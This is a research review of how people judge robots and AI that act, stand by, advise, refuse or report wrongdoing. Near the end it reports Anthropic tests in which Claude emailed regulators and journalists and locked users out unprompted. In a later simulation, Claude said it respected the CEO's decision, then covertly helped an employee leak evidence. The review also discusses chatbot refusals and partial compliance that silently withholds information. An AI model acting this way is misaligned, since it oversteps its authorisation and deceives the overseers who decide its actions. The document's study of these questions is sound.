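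The written explanations also help test whether people who blame an AI are indirectly blaming its makers. People who emphasized the AI's role blamed the developer slightly more than others did. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have treated the AI and its developer as one, while others may have blamed the developer alongside the AI, as people blame a supervisor for a subordinate's mistake.

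People normally blame a person more for acting on a bad reason. But in versions where the AI explained that it had turned Taylor down because she was a woman, people blamed the developer and the user more, while their blame for the AI hardly changed. If people ignore a machine's reasons, even those who are willing to blame it may be doing something simpler than when they blame a human.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) addressed the possibility that people who call a machine responsible mean only that it caused the harm. They told 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a pilot who bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot was either a man or an AI system capable of making its own decisions. Participants rated the pilot's causal responsibility first, then its moral responsibility separately, to make them less likely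 to confuse the two.

People thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI less morally responsible than the human pilot, by between 0.62 and 1.22 standard deviations depending on the country, but still rated it above the middle of the scale overall. They held the general who had sent the aircraft more responsible when the pilot was an AI. The average for pilot and general together hardly changed, as if some of the responsibility had moved from the pilot to the general. But Kneer and Christen note that the general who sent an AI was still held less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. They also cite Feier and colleagues, who found that people in charge can escape more punishment by delegating to a machine than by delegating to a person.

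In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo asked whether people blame a company less when its AI seems more humanlike. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about real-life failures, such as photo software that labeled Black people as gorillas, and divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They also rated how much of a mind the AI had on a seven-point scale. Each extra point went with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 percentage points less for the company.

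The next two experiments gave the AI a personality. In one, an AI that distributed vaccines was described as a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. Participants rated each party's blame separately. They blamed this AI more than one with no such description, by about two-thirds of a point out of seven, but did not blame the company or anyone else less. In the last experiment, Joo went back to having participants divide 100% of the blame among the parties. The 101 participants again gave the humanlike AI a larger share and the company a smaller one.

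The evidence that a humanlike AI protects the company from blame is weak. If shares of the blame have to add up to 100%, a larger share for the AI must mean a smaller share for someone else. The last experiment also relied on one-sided tests (p = .04 for the AI and .045 for the company), and its results would have missed the usual threshold on two-sided tests. Joo adds that the AI always got a smaller share than the humans involved. There is better evidence that people blame an AI more if it seems to have a mind, which is hard to explain if they are only pointing out what caused the harm.

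### Which explanation fits the most results?

The idea that people accept fewer excuses from a machine fits the widest range of results, as long as "excuses" includes any justification, not only the difficulty of killing. It explains how people can want a human and a robot to do the same thing, yet blame the robot more for standing by. It can also explain why orders partly excused the pilots and nurses. The outcomes explanation fits the original 2015 figures at least as well, but it doesn't fit experiments that change the outcome well. Perceived agency may determine how similarly people judge machines and humans, but nobody has yet varied it in a story about a machine that stands by.

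The excuse explanation has an advantage partly because it is flexible, as researchers have usually worked out which excuse people accepted after seeing whom they blamed. It also leaves a good deal unexplained. If a robot has no excuse for standing by, it should have no excuse for killing the miner either, but in 2015 and 2016 people blamed it much less than the repairman for switching the train. Some of that leniency may come from people who refuse to blame any robot. But their refusal doesn't easily explain why a machine that failed to swerve a car got less blame than a human when it shared the driving with a person, but not when it drove alone.

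## How are robots judged when they advise, object or refuse?

Besides taking over or doing nothing, a machine can advise the person in charge, question an order, protest or refuse to carry it out. Researchers have tested each of these responses, but they have usually measured trust, liking or the listener's behavior, and rarely blame.

### Advice in the mine

*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) retells the runaway train story so that a human repairman must choose whether to switch the train. He quickly asks his assistant, either a human or an advanced robot, for an opinion. The assistant suggests switching the train or leaving it alone. The story ends there, so participants judged the advice without knowing whether the repairman took it.

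The researchers recruited 555 people and assigned twice as many to the robot as to the human, because they expected to exclude more of them. Of those who read about the robot, 38.9% rejected it as a target of blame. The researchers also excluded people who thought that merely giving advice deserved no blame, or who divided the blame between the adviser and the repairman. This left 71 to 77 people in each of the four groups, a little over half of the original sample. They gave these average blame ratings on a scale from 0 to 10:

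| Advice | Human assistant | Robot assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the train | 3.30 | 4.16 |
| Leave it alone | 3.39 | 5.26 |

Starr and colleagues analyzed the ratings with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if there is a difference as if there is none, and a factor of 0.1 means they are ten times as likely if there is no difference. A factor near 1 means the data are about equally likely either way, and the researchers treated anything between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

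| Comparison of blame | Bayes factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and human, both kinds of advice | 122.4 | Robot blamed more |
| Robot and human, advising inaction | 69.8 | Robot blamed more |
| Robot and human, advising action | 0.70 | Inconclusive |
| Action and inaction, both assistants | 0.51 | Inconclusive |
| Action and inaction, robot only | 1.35 | Inconclusive |
| Interaction between assistant and advice | 0.44 | Inconclusive |

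The experiment therefore supports the claim that people blame a robot more than a human for favoring inaction. The difference is equivalent to almost 19 points out of 100, about twice what Komatsu and colleagues found when the robot made the decision itself. The experiment leaves open whether people blame a robot more for advising inaction than for advising action, and whether this gap differs between robots and humans. In the experiment, the gap differed by about 10 points between robots and humans, close to what Komatsu and colleagues found, but the groups may have been too small to detect a difference of that size.

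People may forgive a human for standing by because it is hard to bring oneself to kill. In 2015, participants blamed the repairman much less for standing by than for switching the train, but the human assistant got almost the same average blame for either recommendation. Starr and colleagues suggest that people's sympathy may not extend to someone who only gives advice.

However, the difference between the human and the robot was at least as large as in 2015. If this sympathy were the whole reason for the extra blame on passive robots, the difference should have shrunk as well, since neither assistant has to throw the switch. People may think that even recommending a death is harder for a human, or they may blame robot advisers more whatever the robots recommend.

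Participants trusted assistants who recommended switching more than those who did not (4.66 against 3.92 on a scale from 0 to 7; Bayes factor 6,340). They also rated the robot that recommended switching as more capable and reliable than the human who did so. Starr and colleagues conclude that a robot seeking people's approval should recommend the sacrifice, even to a human who might be blamed for making it. The trust ratings support this conclusion much better than the blame ratings do.

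### Whose advice do people trust?

Other research suggests that recommending a sacrifice can make people trust an adviser less. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) found that people expect AI advisers to favor the best total outcome, but distrust advisers who do. According to Medical Economics, participants trusted both human and AI advisers more for following moral rules, especially when the harm was direct.

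The two findings may be compatible if people trust advisers who agree with them. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* tested 32 versions of one dilemma and found that participants' own moral preferences affected their trust far more than any detail of the story. Participants trusted people who made the choice they favored themselves, whether that was to make the sacrifice or to refuse. Most people accept diverting a train, but fewer accept harming someone directly, so the same kind of advice could gain trust in one story and lose it in another. Starr and colleagues asked participants what the assistant should recommend, but did not report trust separately by answer.

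People may agree with a machine's advice and still not trust its moral judgment. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants questioned the robot's moral authority even when its advice matched their own view. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

People seem more comfortable with AI advice on everyday problems. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used dilemmas from The Ethicist, a column in The New York Times. The 187 participants, who included business students, scholars and clergy, found advice from the language model GPT-4 about as useful as the columnist's. When they had to choose, 57% preferred the AI's advice. But people can find advice useful without thinking the adviser understands right and wrong.

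### Questions that imply willingness

A robot that asks someone to clarify an improper order can seem willing to obey it. Many robots ask about an ambiguous instruction before checking whether it is acceptable. If someone orders a robot to punch "the student" and it asks which student, listeners may conclude that it would punch at least one of them.

In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) showed 58 Americans videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory where a computer was running a colleague's experiment. A man told the robot either to inspect "the computer" or to knock it over. There were two computers, so the robot asked which one he meant.

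Before and after this exchange, participants rated whether knocking over a computer was permissible, and whether the robot would think so. Both ratings rose about one standard deviation more among people who had heard the robot ask which computer to knock over (Bayes factors above 300). But only that group had heard anyone propose knocking over a computer, and Jackson and Williams acknowledged that the man's request, or simply thinking about the idea again, might have caused the change.

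Their next experiment, reported in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), largely removes this problem. The robot simulates every possible meaning of an ambiguous command before replying. If several meanings are acceptable, it asks only about those. If only one is acceptable, it says it will assume that meaning and carries out the command. If none is acceptable, it explains why it cannot comply.

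Eighty people watched videos of a man alone in an office telling the robot Pepper to steal "the cash box". In one video, Pepper asked whether he meant the green box or the red one. In the other, it said that it could not steal either box because stealing was forbidden. The request was the same in both videos, so only Pepper's reply could explain a reliable difference in the viewers' ratings.

Participants judged the refusal more appropriate than the question (Bayes factor 7,691) and the robot that refused more intelligent (Bayes factor 798). After the refusal, they also thought it less permissible for the robot to steal the box (Bayes factor 19). The experiment had no version in which the robot didn't reply, so Jackson and Williams could not tell whether the refusal had strengthened the norm against stealing or the question had weakened it.

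### How strongly should a robot refuse?

The nursing experiments suggested that people do not judge a machine more harshly just for disobeying, but the wording of a refusal can still make them dislike a robot.

In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) based their experiment on politeness theory, in which "face" means the public self-image people want to protect. Refusing a request on moral grounds threatens the requester's face, and an open rebuke threatens it more than a tactful question. They predicted that people would want the force of the refusal to match the seriousness of the request.

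In their videos, Pepper teaches two students to play the game Battleship. When one student leaves to take a phone call, the other asks the robot for a hint about how to win, or asks it to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot either asks whether the student should be requesting this or says that the request is wrong. All 58 participants saw the four combinations of request and reply, and rated how likeable the robot was and whether each reply was too harsh or not harsh enough.

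Participants thought the rebuke was much too harsh for the student who wanted a hint. There was only weak evidence that they found the question too mild for the student who wanted to look in the wallet (a Bayes factor of 2.7). The robot became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked the student for requesting a hint. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of a milder refusal. But they tested only one minor and one serious request, and the robot never simply obeyed, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have liked an obedient robot more.

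In an experiment described in PsyPost's *new research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, the right tone for a chatbot also depended on the stakes. Participants generally found a warm chatbot more trustworthy when the stakes were low. When the stakes were high, they credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency, especially if it recommended a difficult trade-off.

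In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) compared refusal with obedience. Their 54 participants, mostly young people in Ukraine, read about ten clearly risky requests. In one, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot either obeys, refuses because it is worried someone could be hurt, or refuses but offers to fetch a dolly. Average trust was 2.84 out of 7 for obeying, 6.11 for refusing out of worry and 6.20 for refusing but offering an alternative.

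The difference is large, but the stories made the danger obvious. The study also did not test a blunt refusal, so it is unclear how much of the trust came from the refusal itself and how much from the robot's concern or its offer of help.

### Robots that protest and then obey

A robot can also object without refusing. In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz tested whether such a protest changes what people do. Students at Tufts University thought they were testing a robot's ability to understand spoken commands. They had to order Nao, a small humanoid robot, to knock down at least one of three towers of cans, and the experimenter told them that knocking down more would be better. Before they began, the robot finished building the red tower and expressed pride in it.

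If a student ordered the robot to knock down the red tower, the robot objected that it had just built the tower. After a second order, it pleaded that it had worked hard on it. After a third, it knelt and appeared to cry, and after a fourth, it obeyed. Some students heard these protests, while others read them on a laptop.

The red tower was still standing after 8 of 21 sessions with spoken protests and 11 of 21 with written ones. This difference could easily be chance (p = .54). Briggs and colleagues suggest that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, although their counts lean the other way. In an earlier experiment by Briggs and Scheutz, about half of the participants spared the tower when the robot protested, and none did when it kept quiet. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (2014), Briggs, Gessell and colleagues found no significant difference between a humanoid robot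 and one that did not look human.

A robot can therefore change a person's mind by protesting, without disobeying anyone. But the students gave up little by sparing the red tower, because they could still knock down the other two. The robot also appealed for sympathy rather than warning that someone would be hurt. The study mainly measured whether students gave way, not whether they thought the robot was right to object.

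### When a language model refuses its user

Most participants in the robot experiments were onlookers, who lost nothing when the robot refused. People who use a language model are less forgiving of refusals, which deny them something they asked for.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to imagine sending a chatbot requests that sounded innocent, such as one for classic jokes. Each request came with a harmless motive, such as compiling a coffee-table book, or a harmful one, such as adapting the jokes to offend people. The chatbot complied fully or gave one of four kinds of refusal:

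- **Direct refusal.** The chatbot said only that it could not answer.
- **Explanation.** It refused and gave its reasons.
- **Redirection.** It refused but offered related information.
- **Partial compliance.** It gave vague, general information without saying that it was holding anything back.

Participants rated every kind of refusal below full compliance on measures such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. They rated direct refusal lowest and partial compliance highest among the refusals, with partial compliance lowering positive ratings by less than half as much as direct refusal. The motive participants were given made almost no difference by itself, even to how ethically appropriate they found the response, but those given a harmful motive reacted more negatively to refusals.

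These ratings are a poor guide to what the public thinks a model should do. Participants played the person making the request, and Zheng and colleagues could not check whether they stayed in the role. The chatbot's answers contained nothing harmful, so participants never saw what a refusal might have prevented. Partial compliance may also be popular partly because users don't notice the refusal and so don't resent it.

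Later papers draw different conclusions from the research on refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) concludes that users generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives over bare denials. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) calls the findings mixed. Politeness theory may explain why no wording pleases everyone. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) notes that criticism can damage the requester's self-image and that even a helpful suggestion can feel like an imposition.

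### Does an objection reduce blame for standing by?

None of these studies tests whether people would blame a robot less for standing by if it had objected first. In the mine case, that would mean comparing a robot that kept quiet with one that warned the repairman that four people would die, was ignored, and did nothing more. Starr and colleagues measured blame before the repairman had decided anything, and they list his response to the advice as a subject for future research. Kuzmenko and Shvai asked how much blame the robot would deserve if something went wrong, but they did not report the average answers, and no robot in their stories objected and then stood by.

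It is hard to predict whether objecting leads people to blame a machine less or more. An objection shows that the machine tried to prevent the harm, which should reduce blame. But it also shows that the machine had recognized the danger, which makes it harder to excuse for doing nothing else.

How people judge a machine that gives a warning may depend largely on what else it could have done. People would probably think better of a passenger who begged a drunk friend not to drive than of one who said nothing, but they might not excuse a passenger who begged while holding the car keys. A warning may likewise excuse a robot that cannot reach the switch more than one standing next to it. Some AI agents can also report a problem to someone other than their user, so people may expect them to do more than warn the user.

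## How do people judge an AI that reports wrongdoing?

An AI that reports its user tells someone else what it has learned, which goes further than warning the user or refusing to help. Psychologists call this whistleblowing when a human does it. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) defines it as reporting another person's unethical behavior to a third party, such as an authority. Researchers have studied human whistleblowers far more than AI ones, so the human findings are a natural place to start.

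### Fairness against loyalty

Waytz and colleagues argue that a potential whistleblower has to choose between fairness and loyalty. Fairness means treating everyone alike, which favors reporting any wrongdoer. Loyalty means owing more to friends, relatives and colleagues, so reporting one of them can look like betrayal.

In the first of five experiments, 83 online participants rated how likely they would be to report seven offenses, ranging from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Their average willingness on a seven-point scale was 5.32 if the offender was a stranger and 4.27 if the offender was a close relative. People who valued fairness more relative to loyalty were more willing to report (r = .28), but neither value reliably predicted willingness by itself.

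The researchers tested whether the values influence the decision by having 142 people write short essays arguing either that justice matters more than loyalty or the reverse. Those who argued for justice were more willing to report offenders, averaging 4.98 against 4.47 for those who argued for loyalty. The essays had the largest effect when the offender was close to the participant. For a family member, the averages were 4.44 in the justice group and 3.56 in the loyalty group. For a stranger, they were 5.48 and 5.37, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A repeat with 151 people, which presented the essay as a separate study to disguise its purpose, found a somewhat smaller overall effect.

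Another 135 people described a real occasion when they had reported someone they knew or decided not to. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who had reported said that fairness had influenced them more than loyalty (7.98 against 4.72), while those who had kept quiet said that loyalty had influenced them more (7.55 against 4.51). People may have settled on a respectable reason afterwards. In the last experiment, 157 online workers wrote about the importance of fairness or loyalty among their fellow workers, and then saw careless work that a previous worker had supposedly submitted. Those who had written about fairness were more inclined than those who had written about loyalty to say that the worker had broken the rules and should be blocked from future studies (4.36 against 3.72 out of 7).

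To apply this account to an AI, we need to know whether people think it owes its user any loyalty. Loyalty should matter little if they see an assistant as a stranger or a piece of office equipment, but if they see it as a confidant, its reports might seem as treacherous as a friend's.

### How observers judge human whistleblowers

Waytz and colleagues measured whether people would report someone, not how they judge a person who does. In a review, Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) found that groups become more cooperative and less selfish when members can blow the whistle. But people who took part in questionable behavior often denigrate those who speak out against it.

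Observers with no part in the wrongdoing judge whistleblowers differently depending on whom they tell. In a German experiment, 742 people imagined working at a hospital where a doctor was billing an insurer for services that patients had not received, and a colleague found out. Participants rated the colleague's moral character at 4.07 on a six-point scale if he told the hospital's compliance department, 3.87 if he told the authorities, and 2.83 if he went to a national newspaper. The newspaper rating was only a little better than the 2.64 he got for telling no one.

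Here people thought worst of the man who did nothing, whereas in the mining studies they blamed the human repairman more for acting than for standing by. But people judged character here and blame in the mining studies. The situations also differed, since Dr. Bauer's report mainly threatened wrongdoers, while the repairman's action killed an innocent miner.

Participants also rated Dr. Bauer's character more highly the more they thought he wanted to do the right thing (r = .78), and less highly if they believed he wanted to harm others or gain an advantage. Motives could matter just as much for an AI, if people think it has any.

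### When people do the reporting

In some whistleblowing experiments that include machines, only people report the wrongdoing. These experiments show how people respond to wrongdoing that involves a machine, but they don't test how people judge a machine that reports wrongdoing.

In an experiment on human and robot teammates, participants could report a wrongdoer who was either a human or a robot and belonged either to their own group or to another. Neither factor affected how likely they were to report, but they thought worse of a wrongdoer from their own group, whether human or robot. Participants also blocked innocent robots seven times and innocent humans once, and reported innocent robots nine times and innocent humans twice, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

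People can also report someone who misuses a machine. Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, using a die-reporting task in which misreporting a roll can increase the payout. Participants instructed either a human or an AI to do the task and specified how strongly to prioritize profit over accuracy. Any dishonest profit could come at a charity's expense. The study had 600 people giving instructions and three language models acting as the AI agents. Delegating to AI harmed the charity more than delegating to humans did.

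The researchers then showed the instructions to 300 observers, who could pay to flag an instruction. Flagging took the instructor's gain and gave it to the charity. Observers were more likely to flag an instruction the more unethical it was, and it made no difference whether a human or an AI had received it. But people had given the AI more unethical instructions, so observers flagged the AI's instructors more often. The extra flagging cancelled out the additional harm from delegating to AI.

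Purcell and colleagues conclude that protecting whistleblowers could be one safeguard against the misuse of AI. Their results suggest that people do not excuse a dishonest request just because it was made to a machine. But the observers saw exactly what the person had asked for, and flagging always worked, while someone who reports a suspicion usually has neither advantage. The study also tested only what people do when they can report someone, so it provides little evidence of how they would judge an AI that reported the same instruction.

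### An AI that reports its user

An AI agent can observe wrongdoing by its producer, its user or another AI agent, and could report any of them. In *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues point out that, unlike an employee, an AI has at least two masters. Its producer built it and can monitor and modify how it works. Its user gives it tasks and can watch what it does, but cannot access its internal workings.

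An AI that reports its producer might protect the user. For example, some websites collect visitors' data even after they refuse consent. A program that detected this could alert the company first, then an auditor, and finally the users and regulators if nothing changed. Companies have little incentive to build such a program because it would cost money and expose their violations, and attackers might exploit it to obtain confidential information.

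Reporting the user is harder to justify, because the AI may be exposing someone who trusted it. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss two cases from earlier work. In one, a smart speaker records people planning a terrorist attack that could kill many. In the other, a smart house detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's bedroom and calls the police. The AI reveals private behavior in both, but the harm it might prevent is much greater in the first. Slavkovik and colleagues think it is unclear what a machine's duty should be in such cases, and they personally favor very strong privacy protection in the home. In *If You See Something, Say Something*, Zenor raises the same issue in law and asks what a home assistant should do if someone shows signs of alcoholism, depression or violence.

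Slavkovik and colleagues treat an AI's report about its user as an exception to confidentiality, like those that apply to doctors, rather than as whistleblowing. They count a report about the producer as whistleblowing only if the AI had privileged access to the information, its claim is coherent and consistent with reliable evidence, and it uses an authorized channel. The AI would normally report to internal compliance first, and go to an independent auditor or a regulator only if the matter was urgent or the company failed to act. The institution would treat any other breach of confidentiality as an unauthorized disclosure. Agrawal and colleagues, whom they cite, use a much broader definition that covers any attempt by a language model to send information outside the conversation without the user's instruction or approval.

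These are proposals by researchers, and nobody knows how far the public agrees with them. No published experiment appears to compare how ordinary people judge an AI that reports its user with how they judge one that stays silent.

The closest evidence comes from *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026), which studied AI systems that check whether a company is following rules set by humans. In the first experiment, 259 people read about an athletic shoe company that wanted to manufacture its shoes ethically. Either an AI or a company executive was responsible for checking, and the story mentioned financial incentives to let standards slip. People were slightly more willing to buy the shoes if the AI did the checking (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale, p = .037).

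In the second experiment, 396 Australian students learned that the company would halt operations whenever the checker flagged a problem, which is a little closer to a report with consequences. They again preferred the AI, both for a milk company (5.14 against 4.64) and for a T-shirt company (4.86 against 4.48). In the third experiment, 299 people evaluating a bank gave higher ratings when an AI did the checking (5.24 against 4.21), and also thought the AI had weaker ulterior motives than the human (3.02 against 4.36). Nyilasy and colleagues argue that this difference in perceived motives explains the preference, since an AI has no desire for money or status. In a later experiment, participants still suspected the AI of ulterior motives somewhat less than the human (4.84 against 5.34) after reading that the checker had previously put profits ahead of ethics.

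If people trust an AI's motives, they might also trust its reports more than a human's. But Nyilasy and colleagues deliberately didn't say whether the checker did its job well, so participants did not judge any actual report or failure to report. The company had also chosen the AI for this work, whereas a user who asks an assistant for help with accounts has not asked it to look for fraud. And participants may have preferred the AI largely because the human was an executive in a company that pays its executives according to profits, which is an obvious conflict of interest. They might have trusted an independent human auditor as much as the AI.

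### Why the dilemma results may not apply

In the mine scenario, people tended to blame a passive robot somewhat more than a passive human. Those results may not apply to reporting, which differs from throwing a switch in at least three ways that could change people's judgments.

The most obvious difference is confidentiality. The robot in the mine has promised no one confidentiality, but an assistant may know about a crime only because its user spoke freely to it. A report can harm that user and can also make others afraid to ask for help with an addiction or a violent partner. People's disapproval of the nursing robot that forced medication on a patient is only partly comparable, because that robot used physical force and followed a doctor's orders, and an AI that reports its user may do neither.

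Readers of a trolley story also know for certain that five people will die if nobody acts, while an AI may have only a few messages as evidence, and these could be a joke, a plot for a novel or a real plan. Even an accurate system can produce mostly false reports if the crime is rare. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations involve a planned crime, and the system correctly identifies 99% of those and 99% of the innocent conversations. It would report 99 planned crimes and 9,999 innocent conversations, so only about one report in a hundred would be right. A story about one justified report leaves out the mistaken ones, and people who approve of the report might reject the policy that produced it.

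When an AI reports wrongdoing, someone else decides what to do about it. People may tolerate this more because they are reluctant to let machines make serious decisions. But they may still blame the machine for doing too little. In the study by Starr and colleagues, people blamed a robot that only recommended inaction more than a human who did the same. An AI also can't control what happens after it reports. The police might send a counselor to the teenager with the marijuana, or they might arrest him, and people may hold the AI partly responsible for either.

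The explanations for the earlier results do not clearly predict how people will judge an AI that reports wrongdoing. If people accept fewer excuses from machines, they should blame an AI more than a human for staying silent. An employee who keeps quiet may be afraid of losing a job or unwilling to betray a friend, and an AI has neither excuse. But people might also give an AI less credit for speaking up, because it risked nothing. They might trust its motives more than a human's and still feel that it should not have been listening.

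### An experiment that would fill the gap

A simple test would adapt the story about the dishonest doctor. An assistant, either a human or an AI, prepares the doctor's bills, notices charges for treatment that patients never received, and either says nothing or tells the hospital's compliance department. This gives the same four versions as the mining studies. The human and the AI would need the same access to the records and to have made the same promises of confidentiality, or people might be judging those differences instead.

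Some participants would say what the assistant should do and what it is permitted to do before learning its decision. Others would rate wrongness and blame after learning it. Researchers should also ask whether the AI should have had access to the records, since someone may object to the monitoring and still think an AI that sees a crime should report it.

Researchers would need about 1,000 people, 250 for each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction at the usual significance threshold. This assumes that blame scores vary about as widely as in the study by Komatsu and colleagues, with a standard deviation of about 28 points out of 100. The AI versions would need more people, to allow for participants who refuse to blame a machine, and researchers should publish the results both with and without these participants.

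Further versions could test what makes a report acceptable:

- **Other responses.** The assistant could raise the problem with the doctor and go no further, or it could report to the authorities or a newspaper. Observers of human whistleblowers distinguish sharply between these recipients, and they may not do so for an AI.
- **Strength of the evidence.** The assistant could find one odd bill or a written admission of fraud. Some participants would later learn that the suspicion was right, others that it was wrong, and others nothing more.
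- **Confidentiality.** The doctor could have known from the start that the assistant might report fraud, or could have had a promise of privacy. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) offers a model for this part. Its survey experiment with 300 American ChatGPT users examined how content, purpose and consent affect their concerns about the handling of their chatbot data.
- **Point of view.** Participants could take the part of the doctor, a patient or an uninvolved colleague. People who imagine being the user may value confidentiality much more than people who imagine being the victim.

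Asking people what would change their minds would be quicker but probably less reliable. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes later research by Dungan, Young and Waytz, including a survey of 150 people from many professions. Concern for others and loyalty were the important factors in whether people blew the whistle, but participants underestimated both and greatly overestimated how much features of the organization mattered.

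Researchers also could not save money by replacing the participants with language models. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) tested this with the story of Dr. Bauer, using 200 invented respondents per model for each version of the story. Their ages, genders and student status matched those in the human sample. The models attributed less malice and more virtue than real people did. An experiment that relied on them could therefore miss the suspicion that makes some people regard a whistleblower as a traitor.

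## How has the public reacted to real cases of reporting and silence?

There are no experiments on AI reporting, so the closest evidence comes from two public controversies. In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 had sometimes contacted the authorities during tests, and many developers were furious. In February 2026, a teenager who had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, drew anger because it had banned her account in June 2025 without telling the police.

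### Claude Opus 4 emails the regulators

Anthropic described the behavior in the model's system card, a document AI companies publish to explain a new model's abilities and risks. The company's testers put Claude in invented situations where the users were doing something seriously wrong. Claude could run commands on a computer, and its standing instructions included phrases such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". Under these conditions, it frequently took drastic steps such as locking users out of systems or sending evidence to journalists and law enforcement.

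In one test, Claude worked as an assistant at a simulated drug company, with instructions to follow its conscience, even against routine procedures. After a simple question from a simulated user, it came across evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial and to falsely describe three deaths as unrelated to the drug. Before the user could intervene, Claude emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and a government inspector general, copying the news organization ProPublica.

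Anthropic also searched 414 automated test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4 and between 36 and 45 for each of three other Claude models. These counts include drastic actions other than reporting, and the testers had deliberately created strange situations, so the counts are not rates of reporting. Anthropic called this kind of whistleblowing "perhaps appropriate in principle" but warned that Claude might act on incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action.

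Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, described the finding on X without mentioning the unusual instructions. He wrote that if Claude thought a user was doing something "egregiously immoral", it would contact the press or regulators, or try to lock the user out. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* collected the replies, mostly from people who build or sell AI tools.

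A co-founder of the AI company Nous Research, who posts as Teknium, asked why anyone would use such a tool when language models commonly mistake a recipe for spicy mayonnaise for something dangerous, and what kind of "surveillance state" the tool's maker was trying to build. The developer Scott David Keefe wrote that "nobody likes a rat" and that even people doing nothing wrong would not want one built in. Ben Hyak, who co-founded a company that monitors AI systems, called the behavior illegal and said he would never give the model access to his computer.

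Bowman deleted the post, saying people were taking it out of context. He explained that the behavior wasn't a new feature and wasn't possible in normal use. VentureBeat, which had initially called it a feature, corrected its article. Some of the anger was therefore about a feature that did not exist. Not everyone was angry. A commentator at O'Reilly, a technology publisher, praised Anthropic for its openness and knew of no case of the behavior outside research.

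The word "rat" implies disloyalty, so at least one critic seems to have assumed that an AI owes its user loyalty. But people who complain on X aren't a representative sample of the public. These critics probably also imagined themselves as the user whose files Claude was reading, rather than as a patient taking the drug. Those whom VentureBeat quoted objected to what the same behavior might do to innocent users, and none argued that the fictional company should have got away with fraud.

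A later simulation drew a more divided response, this time from the researcher who led it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant inside a fictional version of Anthropic. Claude warned the leadership that a new model seemed to have failed a safety test. A simulated Dario Amodei, the chief executive, reviewed the evidence and decided to release the model anyway. Claude replied that it respected his decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee and helped her leak it.

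Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, said "Good on Claude" for saving the world from a dangerous model, but he also called the behavior a clear case of AI out of control. He asked who was accountable, since nobody had told Claude to leak anything or to coach an employee into leaking it. His reaction shows that a person can welcome the result of a report and still deny that the AI was entitled to make it. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, cautioned that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome.

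### The warning that OpenAI did not pass on

Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting allege that an automated system at OpenAI flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). They say a safety team reviewed the conversations and recommended telling the police, but company leaders vetoed this and closed the account instead. OpenAI has said the case did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was "credible and imminent planning" of serious violence. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

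On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

When the earlier ban became known, politicians wanted to know why nobody had called the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, asked the federal government to set a "clear and transparent threshold" for reports to law enforcement, according to paNOW, a Saskatchewan news site. He argued that such a rule would protect the public and also protect companies from privacy complaints. Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, said all options were on the table. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

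OpenAI also promised to loosen its restrictions on referring users to the police and to set up a direct line to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). It agreed to consult experts in privacy, mental health and law enforcement about how to identify and review high-risk cases, and to re-examine past cases that it might now report. These were commitments to the government rather than legal duties.

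### The lawsuits

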